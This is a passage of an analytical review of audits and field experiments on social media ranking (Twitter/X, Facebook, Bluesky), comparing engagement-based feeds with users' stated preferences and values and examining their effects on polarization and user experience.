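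Participants in the audit wanted more than half of the political tweets in the engagement feed and rejected about a fifth, but they wanted these tweets less often than the political tweets they would have seen with no ranking. Short summaries of the audit tend to make this result sound stronger. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a paper about X, cites it as evidence that the timeline amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want. Milli and colleagues use a similar phrase as a heading in their own summary for general readers. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses the audit's data to study which accounts the feed made visible, describes the result more carefully, saying that the feed had more emotional and hostile content and that this was not necessarily what users reported preferring.

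### A feed ranked by users' answers

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each participant. They pooled the tweets from the other two feeds, ranked them by the participant's answer to the value question, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. They did not preregister this analysis and describe it as exploratory.

The new feed scored 1.1 SD higher on stated value than the newest-first feed. A higher score was expected because the researchers chose the tweets using the same answers they then used to score them, but the result does set an upper limit. With perfect knowledge of the answers, a ranking of this pool could have raised the average rating by about 0.40 points, while Twitter's ranking raised it by 0.02. Twitter's ranking fell short of that limit, but no platform could build a feed that reaches it.

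The table shows how the content of each feed differed from that of the newest-first feed, in standard deviations. The last column shows a variant explained below.

| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with animosity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
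| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Feelings about own side | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| Feelings about other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The stated-preference feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, though still slightly more so than the newest-first feed. Engagement ranking had selected about half of the tweets in the pool, so ten tweets drawn at random from the pool would have scored roughly midway between the engagement and newest-first feeds, at about +0.24 for anger and +0.12 for partisanship. The stated-preference feed scored well below both figures, so participants' answers favored less angry and less partisan tweets.

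The stated-preference feed was less partisan than the engagement feed almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other political side, and it showed less animosity because it removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, at 34 percent of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33 percent in the stated-preference feed. Of the feeds that Milli and colleagues compared at this point, the stated-preference feed had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest from the other. Readers' feelings about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between the stated-preference and engagement feeds.

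A feed could therefore match stated preferences much better than Twitter's did and still be hardly less divisive in its immediate effects, as the example of the committed partisan in the opening section shows. The result also makes it less plausible that survey participants answered mainly to appear fair-minded, since they would then presumably have turned down attacks on their opponents as well.

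Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion, where engagement ranking favoured people's own group more than their stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side even on reflection, and not only on impulse. Alternatively, the pool may have been too small. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, participants may have had few civil tweets from the other side to accept.

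The variant in the last column subtracts half a point from any tweet that expresses out-group animosity. A tweet the user wants still scores 0.5 with the penalty, above the 0 for a tweet the user is indifferent to, so the penalty mostly affects the order of tweets that got the same answer from the user. The variant cut the share of political tweets attacking the other side to 17 percent, half the earlier figure, and also reduced attacks on the user's own side. Ratings stayed the same. Users felt slightly better about the other side than they did with the newest-first feed.

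That looks like an improvement with no downside, partly because the scale is coarse. Participants wanted almost two-thirds of the tweets, so a pool of 18 typically contained about 11 wanted tweets for ten places, and the stated-preference feed chose among them at random. Like a click in Besbes and colleagues' model, the value question here shows that someone wanted a tweet but not how much. If participants' favourite tweets included some of the hostile ones, the penalty made the feed worse for them in a way that a three-point scale could not measure. Users also did not ask for the penalty, which reflects the designers' judgment about what is good for public debate.

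### Other explanations for the unwanted political tweets

Milli and colleagues conclude that users' deliberate choices cannot fully explain what the engagement feed selects. That seems right for political tweets. Saying that the feed exploits impulses is a stronger claim, and several features of the audit allow other explanations.

The audit did not measure what participants engaged with. The extension collected public tweets but no likes or clicks, and it collected the tweets before participants had seen them in the feed. The audit therefore compares stated preferences with Twitter's ranking, which depends on Twitter's predictions of engagement. A participant may have received an unwanted political tweet because she tends to react to such tweets, or because the model wrongly predicted that she would. Twitter's experiments on time spent suggest that its predictions worked in general, but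 they don't show that the predictions worked for these tweets.

For left-leaning participants, the engagement feed also raised the share of political tweets that came from the right, from 8 percent in the newest-first feed to 16 percent. For right-leaning participants, the share from the other side was 21 percent in both feeds. More than three-quarters of the sample leaned left, and participants tended to reject tweets from the other side. Some of the dissatisfaction may therefore be with hearing from opponents rather than with anger or hostility. Anyone who thinks people ought to hear from their opponents could then consider the lower ratings acceptable.

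The two feeds differed in content as well as order. News organizations dominated the newest-first feed because they post often. Reuters and the *New York Times* were its two most frequent accounts, and tweets in that feed contained nearly four times as many links as those in the engagement feed. Participants followed the author of 57 percent of tweets in the engagement feed, compared with 69 percent in the newest-first feed. The audit may partly show that people prefer headlines from news organizations they follow to commentary from strangers. That would still count against the engagement feed, but the problem might be where Twitter looked for candidate tweets rather than how it scored them.

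Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned Twitter at the time, appeared 1,387 times in participants' engagement feeds and 151 times in their newest-first feeds, by far the largest gap for any account. They made up about 8 percent of the tweets in the engagement feeds. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the allegation is true, part of what participants rated came from an owner's intervention, not from the use of engagement as a proxy. Milli and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could remove his tweets and check whether the −0.18 result still holds.

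The order of the questions may matter as well. For a political tweet, participants had to say how it made them feel about the left and the right, and often whether it was hostile, just before they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People who had just labelled a tweet hostile might be more inclined to reject it. Participants answered the same questions about political tweets from both feeds, but the engagement feed had more hostile ones, so such an effect would widen the gap. An easy way to settle this would be to run the survey with the question about wanting to see such tweets first.

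### The sample, the setting and the date

The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general. In the audit, 53 percent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 percent of people who used Twitter at least a few times a week in the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. Democrats made up 56 percent of the audit's participants and 43 percent of that comparison group. Only 188 participants leaned right. The audit also required people to install software from strangers on a computer, and about 18 percent of those who agreed to take part never did so. These imbalances could affect the political result most, because the feed treated left- and right-leaning users so differently.

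Survey fatigue is less of a concern than it might seem. Answering up to a dozen questions about each of twenty tweets is a tedious half-hour, and Milli and colleagues discarded the 15 percent of completed surveys that failed an attention check. But because the tweets appeared in random order, careless answers would have affected both feeds equally and mostly obscured the difference between them.

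A harder problem is that people don't normally rate every tweet they see. They scroll past most of what they dislike, and an unwanted tweet that takes half a second to skip does them little harm. But one especially nasty tweet may spoil an evening, and an average over ten tweets would hide that. The audit also covers only the first ten tweets in the feed, while Bouchaud and colleagues found that people viewed about 30 in a session. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they counted only the first five tweets, and found no significant difference between higher and lower tweets among those ten, but they have no data on what came after the tenth.

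Each survey was taken at a single point in time, after the ranking had already influenced both feeds. Creators may have learned to write for the ranking, as in the models of the previous section. Users may also have followed accounts that the engagement feed first showed them, which would add those accounts' tweets to the newest-first feed. Both processes make the newest-first baseline more like the engagement feed. The audit therefore probably underestimates the ranking's total effect on anger and partisanship. The direction of the error is less certain for stated value, because users may be glad to follow some of the accounts they discovered through the ranking.

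X has changed its feed's weights since Milli and colleagues audited it. We need newer data, including the 2026 audit of X described in the next section, to assess whether its current penalties for signs of displeasure have reduced the number of unwanted political posts.

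## Audits against declared values and deliberate choices

Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see particular tweets. The main contribution of a later audit of X, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), is to test the feed against people's declared values. The researchers asked people which values they held and checked whether X's ranking promoted posts expressing them. The audit came out in August 2026, but its data are from September and October 2024, so it can't show whether X's current penalties work either.

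The participants were 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each installed a browser extension that copied both the ranked "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the person follows.

### Scoring people and posts on the same values

Epstein and colleagues used a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with similar ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides, and groups them into four clusters. Participants reported their own values, and a language model scored each post for the values it expressed.

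Readers often disagree about what a post expresses. One person may think a video of a soldier's homecoming is about family, and another that it is about national security. Epstein and others studied this disagreement in *Whose Values?* (2025), collecting 32,370 labels on 5,211 posts from 1,079 people. Their model predicts how a particular reader would label a post, and people agreed with its predictions more than they agreed with each other.

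Epstein and colleagues next measured amplification, meaning X's promotion of posts from followed accounts into the For You feed. They used a regression to estimate how a post's amplification varied with the values it expressed. Because many values tend to appear together, they first compressed the 19 scores into four composite scores, which kept about 90 percent of the variation, and then converted the results back into a coefficient for each value. A positive coefficient means that X tended to promote posts expressing the value, and a negative one means that it tended to demote them. The researchers also estimated coefficients for the four clusters.

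| Cluster | Examples of values | Amplification coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Tradition, societal security, obeying rules | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, novelty, pleasure | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, wealth, power | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, tolerance, equality | −0.054 |

"Conservation" is Schwartz's name for values that favour order and stability. It has nothing to do with protecting nature, which belongs to self-transcendence.

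Epstein and colleagues then compared these coefficients with each participant's own values, using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. For n values without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. The following example uses five of the 19 values, with the study's coefficients and an invented user.

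| Value | Amplification coefficient | Rank by amplification | User's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying rules | +0.023 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Societal security | +0.021 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tradition | +0.017 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Equality | −0.006 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Caring | −0.012 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − 132/120, or −0.1. This user cares most about the value that X demotes most, but otherwise her ranking is close to X's.

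### X's tilt and its users' values

Across all 19 values and all participants, the average correlation with amplification was −0.15, slightly stronger than in the example. The values that appeared most often in posts from accounts people followed correlated with participants' own values at +0.30. People had chosen accounts that roughly shared their values, but X's ranking tended to promote the posts that fitted those values less well.

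The results differed by party, as the next table shows. The last three rows, on likes, reposts and replies, concern the mechanism discussed below.

| Correlation with participants' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values X amplified, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values participants thought X amplified | +0.03 | +0.16 |
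| Values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The preregistered replication reproduced the result for Democrats and the gap between the parties. The result for Republicans changed sign, but was close to zero in both studies. The evidence therefore supports the claim that X's ranking conflicted with Democrats' values, but not that it conflicted with everyone's.

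A negative correlation means only that ranking moved the For You feed away from people's values. The posts being ranked had started out in fair agreement with those values, so the feed as a whole may not have conflicted with them. The amplification measure also leaves out posts from strangers.

Epstein and colleagues appear to have estimated a single set of amplification coefficients from everyone's feeds together, then compared it with each person's ranking. If so, the correlations show that X had an average tilt that many users did not share, but they can't show that X picked the wrong posts for any particular user. The party gap might then mean only that a general tilt towards order and security suits Republicans better.

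Participants thought X's ranking matched their values more closely than it did. They may not have noticed the mismatch, or it may not have involved anything they cared about when they opened the app.

### Replies as the suspected cause

Epstein and colleagues suspect that X's ranking learned this tilt from users' replies. They recorded what participants did on X in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. Participants' likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, since people like posts they agree with. Their replies hardly followed their values and, for Democrats, ran slightly against them, since people often reply to argue.

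Replies made up only 6.8 percent of these interactions. They could still matter a great deal, because the code Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, by Epstein and colleagues' count. (The NYU count given earlier was 54.) If the other 93.2 percent were all likes and X predicted every action as often as it occurred, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight. At the ten-to-one ratio in the August 2026 code, they would supply about 42 percent.

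This could create a feedback loop. A Democrat sees a post that offends her and replies to object. The model raises its estimate of how likely she is to reply to similar posts, X shows her more of them, and she replies again. Republicans would be less prone to this loop if, as the data suggest, the posts they reply to are closer to their own values.

The evidence for this account is thin. The analysis of interactions uses 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Only about 65 of these were replies, divided between the two parties. The reply weight comes from code more than a year older than the feeds. Nobody varied the weight to see whether the feed changed, and Epstein and colleagues say future work needs to test the mechanism causally.

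Their data also fit an explanation that doesn't depend on Democrats' own replies. The posts with the most total likes, reposts and replies from all X users matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If the ranking draws on popularity across the platform, Democrats would see more posts that conflict with their values even if they never replied to any. This resembles the earlier problem of active users whose reactions shape what everyone else sees.

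Press coverage has blurred some of these distinctions. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. The paper's data suggests otherwise, since likes and reposts made up more than 90% of interactions and tended to go to posts that fitted people's values. The article also claims that the feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour, but the study did not track how the feed changed as the algorithm improved.

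### What X says it changed

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded to the study in August 2026. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest reason people saw ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), and that X knew angry replies were leading people to see more of it. He added that in July X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

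Bier's claims are unverified. His statement doesn't define ragebait or explain how X measured the reduction. He had a motive to say that X had fixed the problem, but less of one to say that the reply predictor had caused it, so his claim about the cause deserves more weight.

The published code confirms that X made a change of this kind, although "15x" is misleading. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the author and the viewer follow each other and the post is not a reply or a repost. This raises the weight to 20, four times the usual value.

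This can change the order of posts. In the example from the opening section, a friend's holiday photograph scored 0.15 and ranked below a provocative political post that scored about 0.28. If the user and the friend follow each other, the photograph now scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.30 and ranks first. But the boost applies equally to friendly and angry replies. If the provocative post also came from a friend, its score would rise to about 1.18. X has made it harder for strangers to gain reach by starting arguments, but it still ranks a post higher when it predicts that the post will start one.

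### Sharing a value and wanting a post

Epstein and colleagues' study is observational, so something other than values may explain which posts X promoted. Posts about security and tradition may differ from posts about caring in topic, author or use of pictures, and the ranking may respond to those features. The feeds also date from the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when people may have posted about different things than usual.

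A harder problem is that people may want to see posts that conflict with their values. A pacifist may follow a war closely, and a union organizer may want to know what employers are saying. Someone who values kindness above everything may also find posts about kindness dull. A values questionnaire records stated preferences about how to live, not what to read. This helps explain why Milli and colleagues found that people slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, while Epstein and colleagues found an overall mismatch. The two audits also covered different periods and sets of posts.

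Two experiments by several of the same researchers offer some evidence on how far the two kinds of preference differ. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a tool that re-ranks a person's X feed by values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. The tool multiplies each score by a weight between −1 and 1 that expresses how much of that value the user wants to see, then sorts the posts by the total.

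In the first experiment, 141 people each made four comparisons between their ordinary For You feed and a version that the tool had ranked by one of their most important values. Each version contained 20 posts from a pool of about 270. Participants correctly identified which contained more of that value 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did well with caring (90 percent) but no better than chance with avoiding upsetting others (47 percent).

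In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to pick out the feed the tool had ranked by their settings. They succeeded 63.4 percent of the time. The rate was 72.6 percent for those who moved one slider and 61.5 percent for those who moved more than one.

These figures show that the tool worked, but not that anyone preferred the result. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people to recognize the re-ranked feed, not to choose between the two feeds, and a person can recognize a feed full of posts about humility without wanting to read it.

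Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, settings correlated with answers to a values questionnaire at an average of 0.39. People's values therefore explain some of the variation in the feeds they would build, but not most of it. The correlation may overstate how closely people's values match what they want to see, because they were told to build a feed that matched their values.

For the same 47 people, the order of posts in the re-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average correlation of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But all the posts came from the For You feed, so X had already selected them from a much larger pool. That selection might reflect users' values even if the order of the selected posts doesn't.

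The direction of the changes does agree with the audit. When people chose the mix of values themselves, the re-ranked feeds gained most in self-transcendence, the cluster that X demoted most in 2024, and much less in conservation, which X had promoted.

### Quick choices and slow ones on Facebook

Researchers can find out what people want on reflection by asking about their values or by comparing their hurried choices with their unhurried ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *Automating Automaticity* to study favouritism towards people's own race or religion. They reasoned that snap decisions are more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should be more biased than its users want.

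They set this out in a small model that builds on the impulsive and reflective systems described earlier. Suppose a post is worth u to the user. The probability that she engages with it is

P(engage) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

where g is 0 if the author belongs to her own group and 1 if not, and b is the strength of her bias, which is larger when she chooses quickly. With u = 1, she engages with 73 percent of posts from her own group. For equally good posts from the other group, the figure is 71 percent if b is 0.1 and 67 percent if b is 0.3. A ranking that learns from her clicks would treat the out-group posts as worse.

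Agan and colleagues tested the idea in two online experiments. Participants chose four films from a list recommended by strangers. The recommendations were real, but the researchers attached names to them at random to signal each recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds, and others had fifteen minutes and a much less stressful clock. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of people.

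| Experiment and condition | Extra likelihood of choosing an own-group recommendation | Own-group lead in the algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (981 people), unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | About 1 place |
| 1 (981 people), rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 places |
| 2 (753 white men), unhurried | 0.8 percentage points | 1.9 places |
| 2 (753 white men), rushed | 0.5 percentage points | 3.3 places |

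In both experiments, the algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured the user's own group more. The first result fits the theory well, but the second is puzzling. Participants in the second experiment showed no significant favouritism in either condition, and slightly less when rushed, yet the algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations higher. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which removes noise and makes a small bias easier to detect. That can explain why the rankings were biased, but not why the bias was larger with the rushed data, since the rushed choices were no more biased.

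They then audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts and learns from people's quick reactions as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from people's slower decisions about whom to add. On all nine measures in a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more about adding friends than about reacting to posts.

For the News Feed audit, 662 Americans shared their screens on a video call and rated posts from the first 60 in their feeds on a scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Interviewers noted the apparent race of each poster. Posts people wanted more tended to rank higher. But among posts that a user wanted equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average. In a similar audit of 200 people in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, the corresponding advantage for friends of the user's own religion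 was 1.11 places.

Own-group posts' lead of about one place in 60 was small, but large compared with the effect of users' stated preferences. In the American data, own-group posts in the bottom quarter of users' ratings ranked slightly higher than other posts in the next quarter up. News Feed's order therefore depended only weakly on stated preferences, which may be a bigger departure from what users wanted than the bias itself.

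People You May Know showed no detectable bias in either country. The American estimate was precise enough to rule out an own-group lead of more than about 0.19 places, but the Indian estimate could not rule out a lead of 0.8 places. The contrast between the two algorithms supports the theory, but they differ in many ways besides the speed of users' choices. The researchers also measured preference differently for suggested friends, asking users how familiar the person was rather than whether they wanted to add them.

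Close friendship could also explain the News Feed result. People may interact more with close friends, who may more often share their race or religion, and Facebook may promote those friends' posts for that reason. Agan and colleagues found that the bias remained among posts by people outside the user's family, but they did not separate close friends from acquaintances.

For 104 of the American participants, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7 percent of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 59.9 percent of the ten they had interacted with. The share in Facebook's ranking fell between the shares for users' stated preferences and their interactions, as one would expect from a system that learns partly from behaviour.

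### Why the audits disagree about in-groups

Facebook's ranking favoured people's own racial group more than they asked for, whereas the Twitter audit found that Twitter's ranking favoured users' own political side less than they asked for. People may judge the two kinds of favouritism differently, since many who would be ashamed to prefer friends of their own race are content to prefer their own party.

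The kind of behaviour a system records may also affect whose posts it favours. The News Feed that Agan and colleagues studied ranked friends' posts, which typically draw friendly reactions, and people give those more readily to others like themselves. X also shows posts by strangers, and the replies it rewards often go to opponents. Based on Epstein and colleagues' figures, a feed trained only on likes and reposts would probably lean towards the user's own values, while one trained on replies probably would not. A system that learns from engagement can therefore show people too much of their own group or too much of the other, depending on which reactions it counts.

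On X, replies were the behaviour that fitted people's values worst, which is a problem for one of the remedies Agan and colleagues propose. They suggest that a platform could compare a more automatic behaviour with a more deliberate one, treat the difference as bias, and correct the ranking towards the deliberate one. Writing a reply takes more time and effort than tapping "like", so this method would probably classify replies as more deliberate and give them more weight.

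## Field experiments on polarization and on users' experience

The audits compared feeds with people's answers at one moment. A field experiment changes what some people see on a platform for days or months, then compares them with people who had a different feed. Researchers have mostly run these experiments to test whether feeds polarize people. Some also asked participants about their experience of the changed feed, and those answers are better evidence of whether engagement is a good proxy for what people want.

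Two of the experiments used the platforms' existing feeds. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users newest-first feeds around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned people to X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

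Other researchers changed the feeds themselves, using browser extensions that alter a page before the user sees it. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic (rude or abusive) posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down on X. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. Bluesky, a platform similar to X, lets outsiders supply whole feeds. Brady, Doyle and colleagues built three for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026).

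| Study | Design | Size and duration | Polarization | Engagement | Users' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest-first feed against the usual ranking, Facebook and Instagram | About 23,000 and 21,000 users; three months | No detectable effect | Time and activity fell substantially | Not a headline result |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube | Over 700 users; six weeks | Not a headline result | Time and advertising views fell | Engagement and welfare not necessarily aligned |
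| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down or up on X | 1,256 users; ten days | Feelings shifted by about 2 points out of 100 | No significant change in rates of likes and reposts | More anger and sadness with more hostile posts |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked against newest-first feed on X | About 5,000 users; seven weeks | Political opinions shifted, affective polarization did not | Higher after a switch to the ranked feed | Not a headline result |
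| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings against the usual ones | 9,386 users; six months | Down 0.027 SD | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Down 0.038 SD |
| Brady and colleagues | Engagement, newest-first and "diversified" feeds on Bluesky | 2,000 users; eight weeks | Engagement feed made others seem more hostile | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | Diversified feed enjoyed more than engagement feed after the election |

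### Why the polarization result is contested

Guess and colleagues' experiment is the best-known evidence against the claim that feeds polarize people. Participants with the newest-first feed used the platforms much less and saw noticeably different posts, but their feelings about the two parties did not detectably change. Stray and colleagues list further experiments with Meta, which owns both platforms, that limited reshared posts, demoted sources people agreed with, or removed political advertisements. None detectably changed polarization.

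A newest-first feed changes many things at once, and changes that raise hostility could cancel out changes that lower it. On Facebook, for example, it reduced the amount of uncivil content people saw but increased the amount of political content and content from untrustworthy sources. Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower hypothesis, that feeds polarize people by showing them particular kinds of posts. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. Moving these posts down the feed made people feel warmer towards the other party, and moving them up made people feel colder.

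A second objection concerns the ranking that Guess and colleagues used for comparison. Around the 2020 election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that these emergency measures reduced the misinformation seen by the comparison group. The experiment therefore partly compared the newest-first feed with a temporary version of Facebook's ranking rather than its usual one. Bagchi and colleagues did not show that the measures changed how anyone felt about the other party, but their criticism makes it harder to apply the null result to Facebook's ranking in ordinary times.

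Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that experiments that only switch off a ranking, like Guess and colleagues', could also miss effects it has already had. People who moved from the newest-first feed to X's ranked feed became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was gone. These results don't support the claim about affective polarization, however, because neither switch changed it significantly.

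### Effects near the limit of detection

The experiments also disagree because any effect is small enough to be hard to detect. In a simple experiment with two equal groups and one measurement per person, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true effect in standard deviations. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.1 SD, each group needs about 1,570 people. For 0.03 SD, it needs about 17,400.

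The peer reviews that *Nature* published with Brady and colleagues' study discuss this problem. One referee noted that the original plan could detect effects of 0.10 SD, while an earlier experiment on news subscriptions, with 17,635 people, had found effects on affective polarization of only 0.03 to 0.06 SD. Another doubted that about 530 people per feed would be enough. The final sample of 2,000 has about 670 per feed, enough to detect an effect of around 0.15 SD by the formula above. Repeated surveys make smaller effects detectable, but a null result for polarization from a study of this size would still be weak evidence of no effect.

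Stray and colleagues surveyed people before changing their feeds, so they could measure changes within each person, which made their estimate much more precise. Their polarization index combines people's ratings of each party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. Across the five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.012. This drop is narrowly significant at the 5 percent level.

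The same study's thermometer result is weaker than its summary suggests. The gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other fell by 1.48 points, with a standard error of 0.79. The fall is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to no change. Piccardi and colleagues' 2-point result is for warmth towards the other party alone, not the gap, so the two studies measure slightly different things.

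Participants rated their own side about 40 points higher than the other, so the 1.5-point reduction is less than 4 percent of the gap. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the last four decades, so the change would undo around two and a half years of that growth. One-off exercises designed to reduce hostility lower the gap by 5.4 points on average, but there are serious doubts about how long their effects last, whereas a platform could leave a new ranking in place indefinitely.

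An experiment on individuals might also underestimate the effect of changing everyone's feed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Participants' friends still posted under the old ranking, and politicians and journalists had no reason to change their style for a few thousand people. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect from a platform-wide change, which is plausible, though their experiment could not test it.

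These studies suggest that some changes to ranking can slightly affect how people feel about the other party. They don't establish how much engagement ranking has contributed to polarization. For example, if adding news to a feed reduces hostility, that doesn't show that the old ranking caused it.

### Worse experiences alongside less polarization

Stray and colleagues also asked about people's experiences on each platform over the previous two weeks. The questions came from the Neely Social Media Index, an ongoing survey of social media users. Participants said whether they had:

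- experienced a meaningful connection with others;
- learned something useful or important;
- seen or experienced something that affected them negatively;
- seen something they considered bad for the world.

The index that combines these answers fell by 0.038 SD, so people with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for reduced polarization. The study reports eight survey outcomes for the five rankings together, and a strict correction for eight tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. On the published figures, the experience result would remain significant, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the polarization result, at about 0.02, would not.

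The next table separates the five rankings. An asterisk marks results that pass the ordinary 5 percent threshold.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
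| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

The Add News ranking reduced polarization the most and also worsened users' reported experience the most. The version of the bridging ranking that demoted toxic posts reduced polarization about as much with no significant effect on experience, so reducing polarization doesn't have to make users' experience worse. But these comparisons are rough, because the study was too small to distinguish reliably between the five rankings.

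The two rankings that significantly worsened people's experiences both added posts from accounts participants had not chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have pushed out posts people found meaningful, that negative news is upsetting, and that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted. But Diverse Approval also replaced political posts, without a detectable effect on experience, so replacing posts cannot be the whole explanation. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post about the results, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds that it had no real opportunity to test the rankings on users and improve them first. A platform would normally do this before releasing a new feed.

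The decline was also concentrated among Democrats, who made up 62 percent of the sample. Their index fell by about 0.05 SD, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.015 SD for everyone else. The experiment ran before and after an election that the Democrats lost, and extra political news may have been particularly unwelcome to them. If so, the same rankings might have had a different effect in another year.

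The questions were about what had happened to people, not whether they wanted the feed. For example, a woman who reads a news report about a famine may say that it affected her negatively and that she learned something important, so the report would both lower and raise her score. She may also be glad that the feed showed her a report she would otherwise have missed. Stray and colleagues publish results only for the combined index, so it isn't clear whether people had fewer good experiences, more bad ones, or both.

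The researchers found no effect on well-being, which they measured with questions about feeling cheerful, calm, active and rested. Each week, they also asked users inside the feed whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. Few people responded, and their answers did not differ detectably between the groups. Participants with the new rankings became slightly more trusting of people in general. Overall, the rankings made a few kinds of reported experience a little worse but had no detectable effect on mood.

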